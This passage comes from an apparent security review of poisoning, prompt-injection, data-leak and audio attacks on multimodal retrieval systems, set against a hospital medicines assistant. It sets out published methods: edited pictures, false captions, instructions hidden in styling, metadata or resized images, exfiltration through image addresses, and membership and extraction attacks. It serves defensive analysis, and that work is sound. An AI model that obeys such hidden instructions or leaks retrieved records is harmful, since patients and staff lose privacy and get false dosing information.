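For the global results, the attacker fitted the pictures to every question in the test set, and the researchers measured the damage on those same questions. A supplier attacking the hospital would have to guess what nurses ask. Many questions about medicines are predictable, so the guesses might be good, but the experiment does not measure how well a guessed set would work.

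The two generators, LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat, are also old. They date from 2023 and early 2024, and no hospital would choose either today. These figures show that the mechanism works, but they are a poor guide to how often it would succeed against a current system.

### Editing only the picture

In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, against a more limited attacker. This attacker has no access to the system, cannot write a caption and can add only one picture per question.

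The attacker starts from a genuine picture that answers the question and changes the one detail on which the answer depends. Most of the picture stays the same, so it still matches the question. The system's own captioning model often misses the change. When a model describes a photograph of a rooster, it attends to the whole bird, so the caption can omit an altered number of toes. When the question is how many toes a rooster has, the model attends to the foot, and the false detail can determine its answer.

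Liang and colleagues placed each edited picture among up to 30,000 everyday photographs from either COCO or Flickr30k, two public collections. They searched either by system-written captions or directly in a shared embedding space. The ranges below cover nine captioning models or three shared-space retrievers and, in the last column, six generators.

| Search method | Collection of 30,000 | Edited picture ranked first | System gave the attacker's answer |
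|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | COCO | 57.2–79.8% | 40.2–58.9% |
| Captions | Flickr30k | 67.0–88.0% | 47.1–65.4% |
| Shared space | COCO | 66.8–84.1% | 45.6–61.2% |
| Shared space | Flickr30k | 70.9–87.7% | 48.1–63.9% |

The rates in the last column are close to the product of the rates for the two conditions. The best retriever put the edited picture first for 84.1% of questions on COCO, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the attacker's answer to 69.5% of questions when it received the picture directly. Multiplying the two gives 58.4%, and the highest rate measured for that model on COCO was 59.0%. An operator can therefore estimate the effect of a better retriever, or of a generator that gives the attacker's answer less often, by changing the corresponding rate in the product.

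The attack succeeded less often in larger collections, but the decline was gradual. With captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on COCO, the edited picture ranked first for 92.8% of questions among 1,000 photographs, 85.2% among 10,000 and 79.8% among 30,000. But most of these photographs showed other things. In the hospital's corpus, an altered photograph of a package would be ranked against the genuine photograph of the same package and dozens of nearly identical ones from the same manufacturer, so the retrieval rates could be much lower.

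Even when a generator could answer correctly without a retrieved picture, an edited picture changed its answer to the attacker's in 62.4% of cases on average. Changes of colour succeeded 86.9% of the time and changes to signs 78.6%, compared with 58.0% for changes to the number of objects and 53.9% for changes of layout. The high rates for colour and signs are a concern for a pharmacist who relies on package photographs, because people tell tablets apart by their colour and by the strength printed on the box.

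Liang and colleagues counted only pictures whose edit had worked, which makes the attack look more effective. About 27% of edits failed on the first attempt. Counting those failures would lower the overall range from 40–65% to roughly 29–48%, assuming the mix of edits stayed the same. An attacker could retry failed edits, though, and recover some of the difference. The same model, Gemma 4-31B, planned the edits, checked them and judged the final answers, so any mistake in how it reads pictures could affect both the selection of pictures and the score.

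They also tested whether extra pictures help. In 180 cases where the edited picture ranked first, they gave the generator either that picture alone or the top three. The average success rate fell from 70.6% with one picture to 63.1% with three, and the drop for individual models ranged from 3.3 to 11.1 percentage points.

The two extra pictures came from COCO and were probably unrelated to the question, so they could not contradict the false one. The result is therefore only weak evidence against defences that compare several sources, such as voting across passages. On WebQA, where a genuine picture could appear beside the planted one, the targeted attack in *MM-PoisonRAG* rarely produced the attacker's answer. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and questions, but it suggests that the number of pictures the generator receives matters less for the hospital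 than whether one of them shows the real package.

### Genuine pictures with false words

In path C, the picture is genuine but the text stored with it is false. Whether this works depends on what the retriever compares. *MM-PoisonRAG* tested false captions on unchanged, blank, noisy and unrelated pictures, and the attacker's answer appeared for fewer than 10% of questions. Its retriever compared questions only with pictures, so a false caption could not raise its entry's rank.

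Many systems do search the captions. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, attack a retriever that scores an entry on both parts:

score = α · sim(question, picture) + (1 − α) · sim(question, caption)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the picture counts toward an entry's score. Suppose α is 0.5 and the picture's similarity to the question is 0.3. A genuine caption with a similarity of 0.6 gives the entry a score of 0.45, and a false caption written to resemble the question more closely, with a similarity of 0.8, raises the score to 0.55. The attacker also keeps the caption reasonably similar to the picture so that a simple check for mismatched pairs won't flag it.

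The paper reports an attack success rate of up to 91%. That figure comes from one combination of models on MultimodalQA, with SigLIP as the retriever and BLIP-2 as the generator. Before the attack, SigLIP found the right evidence for only 15.2% of questions, so the false caption had little competition from correct evidence. With the other three retrievers, success on the same questions ranged from 36.6% to 53.0%.

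Even those lower rates probably include some chance matches. Edemacu and Shokri count a success whenever the model's answer appears somewhere in the false caption, so a short answer can match even if the model never saw the caption. With CLIP and BLIP-2, the attack counted as successful for 50.0% of questions, although the retriever picked the false caption for only 40.4%. The fall in accuracy, from 59.6% to 41.3% with CLIP and LLaVA, is firmer evidence.

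Which attack the hospital faces depends on who writes the captions. If the assistant stores the captions that suppliers send with their photographs, a supplier can mislead it with a false caption and an unaltered photograph. If the assistant's own captioning model writes them instead, suppliers can no longer do this, but the image edits that Liang and colleagues describe were designed for that kind of system.

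Path C becomes much stronger when users can submit pictures. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, each question consists of a picture and some text, for example a photograph of a building and a request to name it. The simplest attack copies the user's picture, attaches a false description and plants the pair. No picture can match the user's better than an exact copy. An attacker who has the retriever can instead generate a picture that fits the false description and adjust its pixels until the retriever matches it to the user's picture. A human moderator would then see a picture that agrees with its description.

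The researchers planted five false pairs for each question in a store of 481,782. Across eight models, the copied pictures produced the attacker's answer for 98% of questions on average, and the adjusted ones for 90%. In a second store of 335,135 pairs, the averages were 94% and 86%. The attack's success depended almost entirely on whether the system retrieved the false pairs. In the larger store, when the researchers planted false pairs without fitting them to the question, the retriever picked them 1% of the time and the attack succeeded 2% of the time.

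So a very large corpus does not by itself keep a planted item out of the results. But these rates assume that the attacker has the exact picture the user will submit. Nobody could have the photograph a nurse is about to take of a loose tablet, and a copy of the manufacturer's catalogue picture would match hers less closely. The test also used only 50 questions for each store. The generator read only three pairs per question, so the five planted pairs could fill all three places and leave no genuine evidence to contradict them.

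### Questions the attacker has not seen

In all the experiments so far, the attacker knew the question in advance. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. The systems under attack take a medical image, find the most similar one in a store of images with reports, and use its report to help answer a question, write a new report or classify the image.

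Medical images of one kind look much alike, so it is hard to make a planted X-ray stand out from the real ones for a question the attacker hasn't predicted. The similarity also makes the corpus easy to summarise. The attacker takes a sample that resembles the corpus, sorts it into 40 groups and finds the typical embedding of each. The attacker then plants one image per group, with small pixel changes that move its embedding towards the typical one. Together, the planted images cover a wide range of possible questions but make up less than 1% of the corpus.

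The accompanying reports are subtly false. Current models often reject an outright medical error, so the attack makes changes that a clinician might attribute to judgement, such as altering how severe a finding sounds or how soon the patient needs a follow-up. A leaflet that slightly misstates a dosing interval would be harder for the medicines assistant to reject than one that multiplies the dose by ten.

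Yang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5 and the specialist medical model LLaVA-Med, on three sets of tissue images and two of chest X-rays. Performance fell by 8.78% on average, but the drop varied widely. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect), GPT-5's score on yes/no questions about one X-ray set fell from 93.9 to 92.0 with one retriever and 93.5 with another. On one of the tissue sets, its score fell from 92.0 to 77.4 and 68.6 with the same retrievers.

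The average of 8.78% can't be compared with the much higher success rates in the other experiments, because those attackers wanted a particular false answer to a particular question, while this one wanted more mistakes anywhere. A small rise in errors across every ward could harm more patients than one wrong answer about one tablet, and staff would have more trouble noticing it.

The average also includes the many questions for which the retriever never picked a planted image. Yang and colleagues report separate, much lower scores for questions where it did. On yes/no questions about the other X-ray set, GPT-5 scored 73.2 on a clean corpus and 50.0 on this subset. Some of that gap may exist because the images for which the retriever picks planted ones are harder to read anyway.

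Performance recovered when the researchers removed either the altered images or the false reports. False reports with unaltered images seldom reached the model, and altered images with true reports did little harm when they reached it. The altered image and the false report therefore both matter, even when the attacker cannot target a particular question.

The attacker still needs a sample that resembles the corpus. Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could gather one by querying the system and collecting what it retrieves. In the hospital, a staff member could do this through the ordinary question box. A supplier could skip this step, because package photographs are public and those from one manufacturer tend to look as similar as chest X-rays.

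### An altered picture in the question

In path E, the attacker changes the picture that the user submits, not the corpus, so that the picture's embedding moves towards the wrong item. The mathematics is the same as for a planted picture, except that the user's picture changes and the corpus item is the target.

The medicines assistant accepts only typed questions, so attackers cannot use this path until the hospital lets staff attach photographs. Their main difficulty would then be getting an altered picture to someone who will submit it. The risk comes from pictures that staff get from elsewhere, such as a supplier's email or a website, rather than photographs they take of tablets on the ward. A curious or malicious member of staff could also submit altered pictures directly.

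An attacker who alters only the question can send the nurse to a genuine leaflet for the wrong drug, but cannot add a false one. Someone who also has a supplier's account could plant a false leaflet and then alter pictures so that the search retrieves it. Neither *Poisoned-MRAG* nor Yang and colleagues altered the user's picture, although both studied systems that accept one. Their results show that small pixel changes can redirect a search that matches one picture against others, but not how often such changes would still work after, for instance, a phone's compression or a screenshot.

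### Getting into the corpus

Every experiment that plants an item assumes that the attacker can get it into the corpus. The researchers added their passages and pictures to a test collection themselves. They did not have to persuade a website's editor, pass an upload check or wait for a crawler to visit. The published success rates therefore begin once the item is in the index, and the hospital has to supply the missing first factor:

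P(false answer) = P(item enters) × P(retriever picks it) × P(generator follows it)

Each factor after the first assumes that the previous step has succeeded. The first factor depends almost entirely on the source. If a manufacturer publishes a false statement on its own website, the crawler adds it to the corpus at its next visit, because nobody reviews the page before it is indexed. Someone who steals a supplier's password must get past any checks the portal makes, and an attacker with no account has to break into a site that the hospital already copies.

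Suppose an altered package photograph succeeds 59% of the time once it is in the index. If a pharmacist compared every uploaded photograph with the real package and caught nine in ten false ones, about 6% of attempts would still succeed. The rate would stay at 59% for a photograph that arrived through the manufacturer's website, because no pharmacist checks that source.

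## Hidden instructions and leaks of private material

In paths A to E, an attacker misleads the assistant with false or wrongly matched material. In path F, the planted item contains an instruction, and all its information about medicines may be correct. For example, a supplier could upload an accurate leaflet with a hidden instruction to include a patient's details in the assistant's answer. Path I needs no planted item, because anyone with a staff login can try to obtain private records by asking questions.

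### Why a model obeys text it has retrieved

*Walking the Embedding Space* (Jica, Verberne and colleagues, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues (2023) with introducing indirect prompt injection. The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and retrieved passages in one sequence. In an ordinary database program, a programmer can send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Developers of language models mark where each part of the input begins and train the model to give the operator priority, but the model learns that priority from examples and can get it wrong. If a retrieved leaflet contains the sentence "Answer in French", the model may answer in French.

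Medicine leaflets make this harder because they consist largely of instructions. The assistant should pass on "do not crush" and "ask a pharmacist first" to the nurse, but ignore any instruction meant for itself. A filter that removed every command from the leaflets would also remove the safety warnings.

Google (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invitations among the places where attackers hide instructions telling a model to send out a user's data. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) argues that developers can't solve the problem permanently, because the models, what they can do and the content they read keep changing.

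A hidden instruction can affect the model only if the retriever selects the text that contains it. Software cuts a leaflet into pieces, so an instruction in the footer may end up in a different piece from the passage on crushing tablets, and the model may never read it. An attacker can avoid this problem by making an item that matches almost any question, as in path D. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on image search in which researchers built one such item from 100 random queries. It ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries. The global attack in *MM-PoisonRAG* left open whether an attacker needs to know the test questions, and this result suggests that a small sample of queries may be enough.

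### Where instructions hide

A web page's styling can make text invisible in a browser, but a crawler's software often keeps the words and discards the styling. Text that pharmacists cannot see on the manufacturer's website may therefore look like any other sentence in the index.

| Hiding place | What a person sees | How the instruction reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Text styled to be invisible | Nothing | The software extracts the words without their styling |
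| Comments in a page's code | Nothing, unless they open the code | The software passes on the raw code |
| Metadata, such as a page's description | Nothing, unless they open the code or the file's properties | The software indexes the metadata with the content |
| Faint text drawn into a picture | An ordinary picture, perhaps with slight marks | A captioning model or the generator reads the words |
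| Text that appears only after resizing | An ordinary picture at full size | The model reads a smaller copy in which the words are legible |

An attacker can hide words in a large picture because many systems shrink large pictures before a model reads them. Shrinking merges or drops neighbouring pixels, and the attacker can arrange the pixels so that the words appear only in the smaller copy. A pharmacist who approves the original photograph therefore doesn't see the words that the model reads.

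Jica and colleagues tested how well instructions inside pictures work, using an attack (described below) that tries to make a system copy its private images. With 500 queries to each of three image stores, the attack recovered 585 distinct images when the instruction was in the picture and 607 when it was in the typed request. The model evidently followed the instruction almost as well from the picture. The researchers ran no detector and did not measure how visible the faint text was to people, so the test doesn't show that such instructions escape notice.

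Other attackers change a picture's pixels so that it steers the model without containing any readable words. According to Jica and colleagues, this requires access to the model's internal workings, so a supplier is less likely to do it. A supplier could more easily add an instruction to the small print already on a package, where it would hardly stand out in a photograph.

### What researchers have found on the open web

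In April 2026, Google published the findings of a search for such instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Google used software to pick out pages with typical phrases and its Gemini model to check whether the text was out of place, and then people reviewed the results. Most initial matches were harmless, since many came from articles that explain prompt injection.

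Many of the genuine instructions were harmless too. Some site owners played pranks, asked AI systems to add context to their summaries, or tried to keep AI systems away. Others promoted their own businesses. One page directed AI systems to a second page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several commands to delete a user's files, but most looked like experiments or jokes. Few used the more advanced methods that researchers had published.

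The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of pages, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. A search for known phrases misses unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media. The archive also contains no private uploads, so the hospital can't use it to estimate how often a supplier's leaflet would contain an instruction.

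The security company Forcepoint searched live websites for similar phrases. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten instructions it found. Four were in comments, four in text hidden by the page's styling, one in metadata and one in plain view. One was a set of steps for the AI system to make a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another was a request for a secret key.

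Sewani presents all ten as evidence that attackers are using the technique, but reports no victim and no test of whether any model followed the instructions. Some were probably not serious attacks. One asked for a poem about corn, and another tried to fill summaries with the word "cows". The request for a secret key also mentions a "flag", which in hacking competitions is the text contestants must find, so that page may belong to an exercise. Sewani takes the similar wording on several sites as a sign of organised tools, but Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers both studies, reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

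The medicines assistant can't make payments or delete files, so several of these instructions would be useless against it. But five of the ten are meant only to change or block the model's answer, which requires no such abilities. A manufacturer could use the same approach on its page to make the assistant recommend the company's drug or refuse to discuss a rival's.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026 by Zscaler, another security company, goes further by testing real malicious sites on models. One site posed as software documentation and told AI agents to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent that could browse and make simulated payments without a spending limit. Four paid: two Llama models from 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they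 were larger than the amount the site requested, so they are not evidence that the site had fooled an AI agent.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text that called the site the authoritative address. The results depended on what else the model could read.

| What the model received | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the official one | None of 26 |
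| The fake site and other web pages, without the official site | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Only two models failed, and Zscaler gives a single verdict for each model, so the test is weak evidence of which model is safer. The effect of the official site is more useful to the hospital. As in the WebQA experiments with planted pictures, a model seems to resist false material better when it can also see the genuine item. A reference page helps the model judge which site is real, but it may not stop the model from obeying a hidden instruction in a page that comes from the manufacturer.

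### How private data leaves

An outside attacker can use a hidden instruction to steal data only if the system can read private material, read content the attacker wrote, and send data out. The medicines assistant meets all three conditions because it draws on incident reports, reads suppliers' leaflets, and displays links and remote images.

The stolen-password chain described earlier sends a patient's name out in the web address of a remote image. This works because a web address can contain data as well as a location. The address of a search results page, for example, usually includes the search terms. The attacker's server doesn't need to return a picture, so the nurse may see only an empty space.

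A link works in a similar way, except that the nurse has to click it. On most systems, having to click would protect some users, but an assistant that cites its sources encourages people to click links to check its answers, and an attacker's link could appear under the title of a leaflet.

Security companies have demonstrated this kind of theft on widely used products. Habler and colleagues describe GeminiJack, an attack by Noma Security on Google's Gemini AI search. A single shared Google Doc with embedded instructions made the system send out months of private emails and documents without the victim clicking anything. Habler and colleagues list GeminiJack among "real-world incidents", but it was a demonstration of a flaw, and they mention no criminal use of it.

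In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with private files and put data from those files into the address of an image, which the browser loaded automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers were affected.

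In both cases, the attacker added material to the corpus without breaking in, by sharing a document or sending an email. The supplier portal gives outsiders a similar opportunity. Removing any one of the three conditions would stop the theft, although a hidden instruction could still alter the answer. The hospital could remove a condition in several ways, such as adding access checks to the incident reports or banning remote images.

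An attacker who can log in needs neither a hidden instruction nor a remote image, because the answer appears on their own screen.

### Asking whether an item is in the store

An attacker who uses membership inference learns only whether the corpus contains a particular item, but that fact can itself be private. If a person's scan is in a cancer clinic's store, that person has probably been to the clinic.

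Al-Lawati and Wang (2026), in *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?*, submitted pictures to a test system and asked whether each was identical to any of the retrieved ones. If a submitted picture is stored in the system, the retriever almost always finds it, because an exact copy is the closest possible match.

They used four collections: everyday photographs, radiology images, Pokémon drawings and pictures from a retrieval benchmark. In each, they placed a random half of the test pictures in the store and asked about all of them. Three small vision-language models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, gave the answers. Al-Lawati and Wang score the attack with F1, which combines precision P, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of stored pictures that get a "yes":

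F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With radiology images and the model Qwen2.5-VL, every "yes" was correct (P = 1) and the attack identified 80.6% of the stored images (R = 0.806), which gives an F1 score of 0.893. This was the lowest F1 score in the experiment, and the highest was 0.993.

An operator might alter pictures before storing them, such as by cropping them or adding noise. Al-Lawati and Wang tried six such changes on the everyday photographs. The attack's average F1 ranged from 0.96 for the least effective change to 0.60 for rotation, and they still consider 0.60 a real risk. But half of the test pictures were in the store, so an attacker who always guessed "yes" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. A score of 0.60 could therefore mean that the attacker learned nothing, or that the attacker missed most of the stored pictures but was right with every "yes" guess, which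 would still be a serious leak.

The even split also makes the attack look more effective than it would be if few of the attacker's pictures were in the store. On the retrieval benchmark, the model InternVL3.5 had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.995, so it wrongly said "yes" to about 22% of the pictures that were not in the store. Suppose an attacker had 1,000 pictures, of which only ten were in the store. At the same rates, the model would correctly identify all ten but would also say "yes" to about 216 others, so a "yes" would be very weak evidence that a picture was in the store. The attack is more dangerous when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that a particular item is there, as a colleague of the nurse in an incident report might.

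### Recovering the words stored with a picture

Al-Lawati and Wang then asked the system to repeat the caption of a picture they knew was in the store. In a hospital's image archive, the caption might contain a diagnosis. The three models returned the exact caption for 47% to 84% of the everyday photographs but 38% to 45% of the radiology images.

The reranker explains much of that gap. It compared the submitted picture with the stored captions, and a radiology caption often has little visible connection with its image. The five entries that reached the model therefore included the right one only 60% of the time. Without the reranker, the right entry always reached the model, and the success rate on radiology images rose to between 54% and 78%.

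Giving the model more entries has a less predictable effect. Al-Lawati and Wang's figures show a consistent benefit to the attacker for only one of the three models, although they write that more entries consistently help. When they gave the model 20 radiology entries instead of five, the attack's success rate rose from 45% to 70% with Qwen2.5-VL and fell from 41% to 34% with InternVL3.5. The extra entries make it more likely that the right caption is present, but they also give the model more captions to confuse it with.

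An unsuccessful attempt may still harm someone. When the right entry did not reach the model, the answer often matched the caption of another retrieved picture. These answers count as failures in the experiment, although they give the attacker a different patient's record.

### Copying the store

In an extraction attack, the attacker starts with none of the corpus's items and tries to copy as many as possible. In *Beyond Text*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sent 500 typed prompts to each of several stores of images and recordings. Each prompt combined a random fragment of web text, which varied what the retriever picked, with a request that the model repeat the retrieved material.

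The results below are for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with one retrieved item per prompt.

| Store | Items in store | Distinct items retrieved | Distinct items leaked | What counted as a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology images | 79,789 | 101 | 77 | An output image with enough matching local details |
| Handwritten pages | 1,539 | 75 | 75 | Over 80% of the words |
| Everyday photographs | 10,539 | 105 | 73 | A description that another model scored above 80 |
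| Medical recordings | 33,079 | 211 | 183 | Over 80% of the words |
| General speech | 50,870 | 177 | 170 | Over 80% of the words |

The prompts retrieved very little of each store, but the model revealed most of what they retrieved, so the retriever limited the leak more than the generator did. Random web text is a poor way to search a medical archive, and a hospital employee who knew the names of drugs and wards could probably retrieve far more with the same number of questions.

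The result for handwritten pages is the most worrying for the hospital. If some incident reports are scanned handwritten forms, the assistant could reveal their contents even though it answers only in text.

Jica and colleagues replaced the random prompts with a search guided by earlier results. They attacked systems that take a picture and return a picture, such as a medical assistant that finds a comparable scan. The attacker blends a picture of their own with one the system has already leaked. The blend tends to fall between the two in the embedding space, where the retriever may find something new. The attacker keeps using pictures that continue to produce new results and gradually drops the others.

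After 2,500 queries with an image-generating version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack had reached 909 distinct radiology images, 1,043 scanned documents and 631 general pictures. A version of the attack that used only the attacker's own pictures and did not learn from results reached 263, 187 and 354, respectively. The last 500 queries added between a fifth and a third as many new items as the first 500. The hospital would therefore need to set a low query limit to stop an attacker before the most productive part of the attack was over.

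Jica and colleagues built the systems themselves and left them undefended, so these attacks did not have to overcome production safeguards. They also ran each configuration only once, so small differences between models or stores may be due to chance.

### Why the leakage figures don't compare

Radiology images from the same public collection, ROCOv2, appear in all three studies, which makes it tempting to put the results side by side.

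| | Zhang and colleagues | Al-Lawati and Wang | Jica and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker starts with | Random web text | The exact picture | Similar pictures |
| Images in the store | 79,789 | 2,500 | 79,793 |
| Attempts | 500 | 500 per run | 2,500 |
| What counts as a leak | A copied image | The exact caption | A copied image |
| Success rate | 76% of retrieved images | 38–45% of submitted images | 65% of retrieved images |
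| Share of the store leaked | 0.10% | Not measured | 0.74% |

The ranking of the two extraction studies depends on the denominator. Zhang and colleagues copied a larger share of the images they retrieved, but Jica and colleagues copied more than seven times as much of the store, using five times as many queries. The caption figure doesn't belong in this ranking because those attackers already had the image and were trying to extract its caption.

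Even the two rates for copied images measure different things. Both studies used Gemini models and counted a copy when more than a tenth of an image's local details matched, as measured by SIFT. But they used different versions, and Jica and colleagues first shifted and stretched each output to align it as closely as possible with the original, which makes a match more likely.

SIFT also produces false alarms on unrelated pictures. *Walking the Embedding Space* gives the rate as 5.2% to 12.7% in one place and as one to two pairs in ten in another. The model also sometimes copied the attacker's own picture instead of the retrieved one. For radiology images with Gemini, 593 distinct outputs matched the retrieved picture and 546 matched the submitted one. Some matched both, because the submitted picture could include part of an earlier leak.

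The choice of measure can reverse a result. Jica and colleagues compared Gemini with Lumina, an open model, on scanned documents. Gemini made 566 distinct copies and Lumina 208 when measured with SIFT, but Gemini made 335 and Lumina 603 when measured by the broad pattern of light and dark. Most documents are dark marks on a white page, so Lumina could pass the second test with pages of illegible noise. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with medical recordings. With MiniCPM-o, 207 of the 211 retrieved recordings counted as copied under a measure based on pitch, but only 84 did when a model judged whether two recordings were the same.

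The hospital's assistant takes typed questions and answers in text, so a tester could already try prompts like those of Zhang and colleagues. Attacks that submit pictures would become possible only if staff could attach photographs. The tester should count how many people a colleague could identify after a fixed number of questions, because counting copied words would miss much of the danger. One answer might mention that an insulin error happened on a certain ward, another that it happened on a night shift, and a third that the nurse had just joined the team. Together these answers may identify the nurse, even though none of them copies a sentence from the report.

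## Attacks through audio and video

The hospital's recorded briefings and training videos can carry the same false claims and hidden instructions as its leaflets and photographs. Staff listen and watch, while the assistant mostly reads text that software makes from the recording or looks at a few still images from it. Attackers exploit that difference in paths G and H. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave a file straight to a model, with no corpus or retriever. The success rates therefore don't measure how often a search would find the recording.

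### A transcript that differs from the recording

Because the retriever and the generator work from a briefing's transcript alone, they treat a wrong word in it as something the pharmacist said.

Researchers measure transcription mistakes with the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate is (S + D + I)/N, where S is the number of wrong words, D the number missing, I the number added, and N the number the speaker said. If a pharmacist says "do not crush these tablets" and the transcript leaves out "not", the word error rate is 1/5, or 20%. Leaving out "these" would give the same rate but do no harm.

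Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, altered recordings of people reading English aloud, aiming to keep the words clear to a listener. The word error rate of Whisper-small, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, rose from 4.75% to 75.43%. Neither retraining the recogniser to resist attacks nor filtering the sound brought the rate below 57%. But Whisper-small was the easiest target, because the researchers had used it to make the alterations. The same recordings produced an error rate of 53% on the larger Whisper model and about 40% on two recognisers of a different design.

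This attack causes transcription errors, but the attacker cannot choose which ones. If half the words in a briefing were transcribed wrongly, the retriever would probably not pick it for the right question, and the pharmacist's warning would in effect disappear from the corpus. The retriever would then be more likely to pick a false leaflet on the same subject. Even without an attack, an error rate of 4.75% would put about 70 mistakes in a ten-minute briefing of 1,500 words, and a small recogniser would probably do worse on drug names than on audiobooks.

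Making a recogniser write a particular sentence is harder. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, tried this with full access to the recogniser, playing the audio through a portable loudspeaker into a laptop's microphone. After 11.5 hours of computing, the best version produced the exact sentence in four of ten playbacks. The failures were often close, with only 9% of the words wrong on average. People could still hear the alteration as noise, which an organiser at a briefing might notice or blame on a poor microphone.

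An attacker who can tamper with the recogniser has an easier task. In *GhostWord* (2026), a trigger sound makes a tampered recogniser replace one chosen word with another. The attack succeeded 89.2% of the time on Whisper Medium and 82.5% on MMS, another speech recogniser, when played through a loudspeaker. A guest speaker could not do this with a recording alone, because the hospital would first have to install a tampered model. The hospital's software checks are therefore the best defence against this attack.

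### Instructions in the sound

A guest speaker can say a sentence addressed to AI systems, such as an instruction to recommend one company's product first. The speech recogniser turns it into text, and the generator may follow it for the same reason it may follow an instruction in a leaflet. Everyone at the briefing would hear the sentence, but someone who edits the recording later could add it to a part that few people play.

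Attackers can also steer a model with an altered sound that contains no words people can hear. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 open audio-language models, which take in sound directly. They altered 15-second clips and made the changes resemble an echo in the room. The attacker knew the model's internal workings but not what the user would ask. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on what the attacker wanted the model to do. Success rates were much lower, at 15% to 42%, for one older model, SpeechGPT.

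Chen and colleagues then sent clips to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. The medicines assistant can't send emails or download files, so only the attacks that alter answers are relevant to it. The clips made the agents give false information in 37% to 83% of attempts and insert the attacker's link in 14% to 67%. A first attempt would probably succeed less often, because the researchers used only clips that had already worked on a related open model. All three agents also ran on fairly small models, the largest with 24 billion parameters.

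An audio attack's success depends as much on how the sound reaches the model as on the sound itself. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) made short noises that caused the model Qwen2-Audio to write a chosen command. Every noise worked when given to the model as a file. When they played a noise on a laptop and recorded it with a phone, it never worked unless they had prepared it for playback, and with the fullest preparation it worked all ten times. The model received only the noise, whereas a retrieval system would add a question and other passages.

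| Target | What the attacker needs | Supplied as a file | Played through a loudspeaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 open audio-language models (Chen and colleagues) | The model's internal workings | 79–96% on average | – |
| Three commercial voice agents (Chen and colleagues) | A related open model | 14–98% | – |
| Qwen2-Audio (Sadasivan and colleagues) | The model's internal workings | 100% | 0–100% |
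| Wav2Vec2, a speech recogniser (Protopopov) | The recogniser's internal workings | – | 0–40% |
| Tampered Whisper Medium and MMS (*GhostWord*) | Control of the recogniser | Somewhat higher than through a loudspeaker | 89.2% and 82.5% |

The hospital should therefore worry more about people who can supply or edit a file than about a guest who plays a clip in the seminar room. Ordinary processing may weaken a played clip further. In Sadasivan and colleagues' test, the re-recorded noise stopped working after any change to its sample rate (sound measurements per second), although an attacker who expected the change could try to allow for it.

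The attack also works less often in longer recordings. When Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of a one-minute recording, the attack succeeded 97% of the time, but in a ten-minute recording the rate fell to 58%. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised it to 89%. They ran this test on only one small model and tried only to make it act as if it could not hear the recording.

A retrieval system could strengthen the attack by cutting recordings into pieces, because the model might then receive the altered seconds with little genuine speech around them. But five-second pieces would also break up a 15-second attack, which could weaken it. On another model, the attack was less successful with 7.5-second clips than with longer ones. Chen and colleagues mention assistants that fetch recordings from the web as possible targets but did not test the attack through a retriever.

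### Searching the sound directly

A system that embeds recordings directly avoids transcription errors during the search, but staff then have no transcript to check.

An attacker can change a recording slightly so that its embedding moves towards chosen text, as with planted pictures. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) tested this on ImageBind, a model that places several media in a shared space, and in some tests on AudioCLIP. Altered audio misled audio-text matching about as well as altered pictures misled picture-text matching. The datasets included AudioCaps, which is mostly everyday sounds, so the result may not carry over to an hour of speech about medicines.

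An operator who embeds audio directly still has to consider whether the generator will receive the sound itself or a transcript made after the search. Passing on the sound also exposes the system to attacks on audio-language models, while using a transcript reintroduces the speech recogniser's errors.

### Cloned voices and false labels

A recording made with a cloned voice can be false even when its transcript is accurate. For example, someone might submit a briefing in which the chief pharmacist appears to approve a higher dose. The recogniser keeps only the words, so the cloned voice has little effect on the search. But the voice may persuade the education team to accept the file, and later persuade a doctor who plays the cited passage and recognises the speaker. Comparing the sound with the transcript would not reveal the problem. The hospital needs to know who made the recording, which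 a signed record could help establish.

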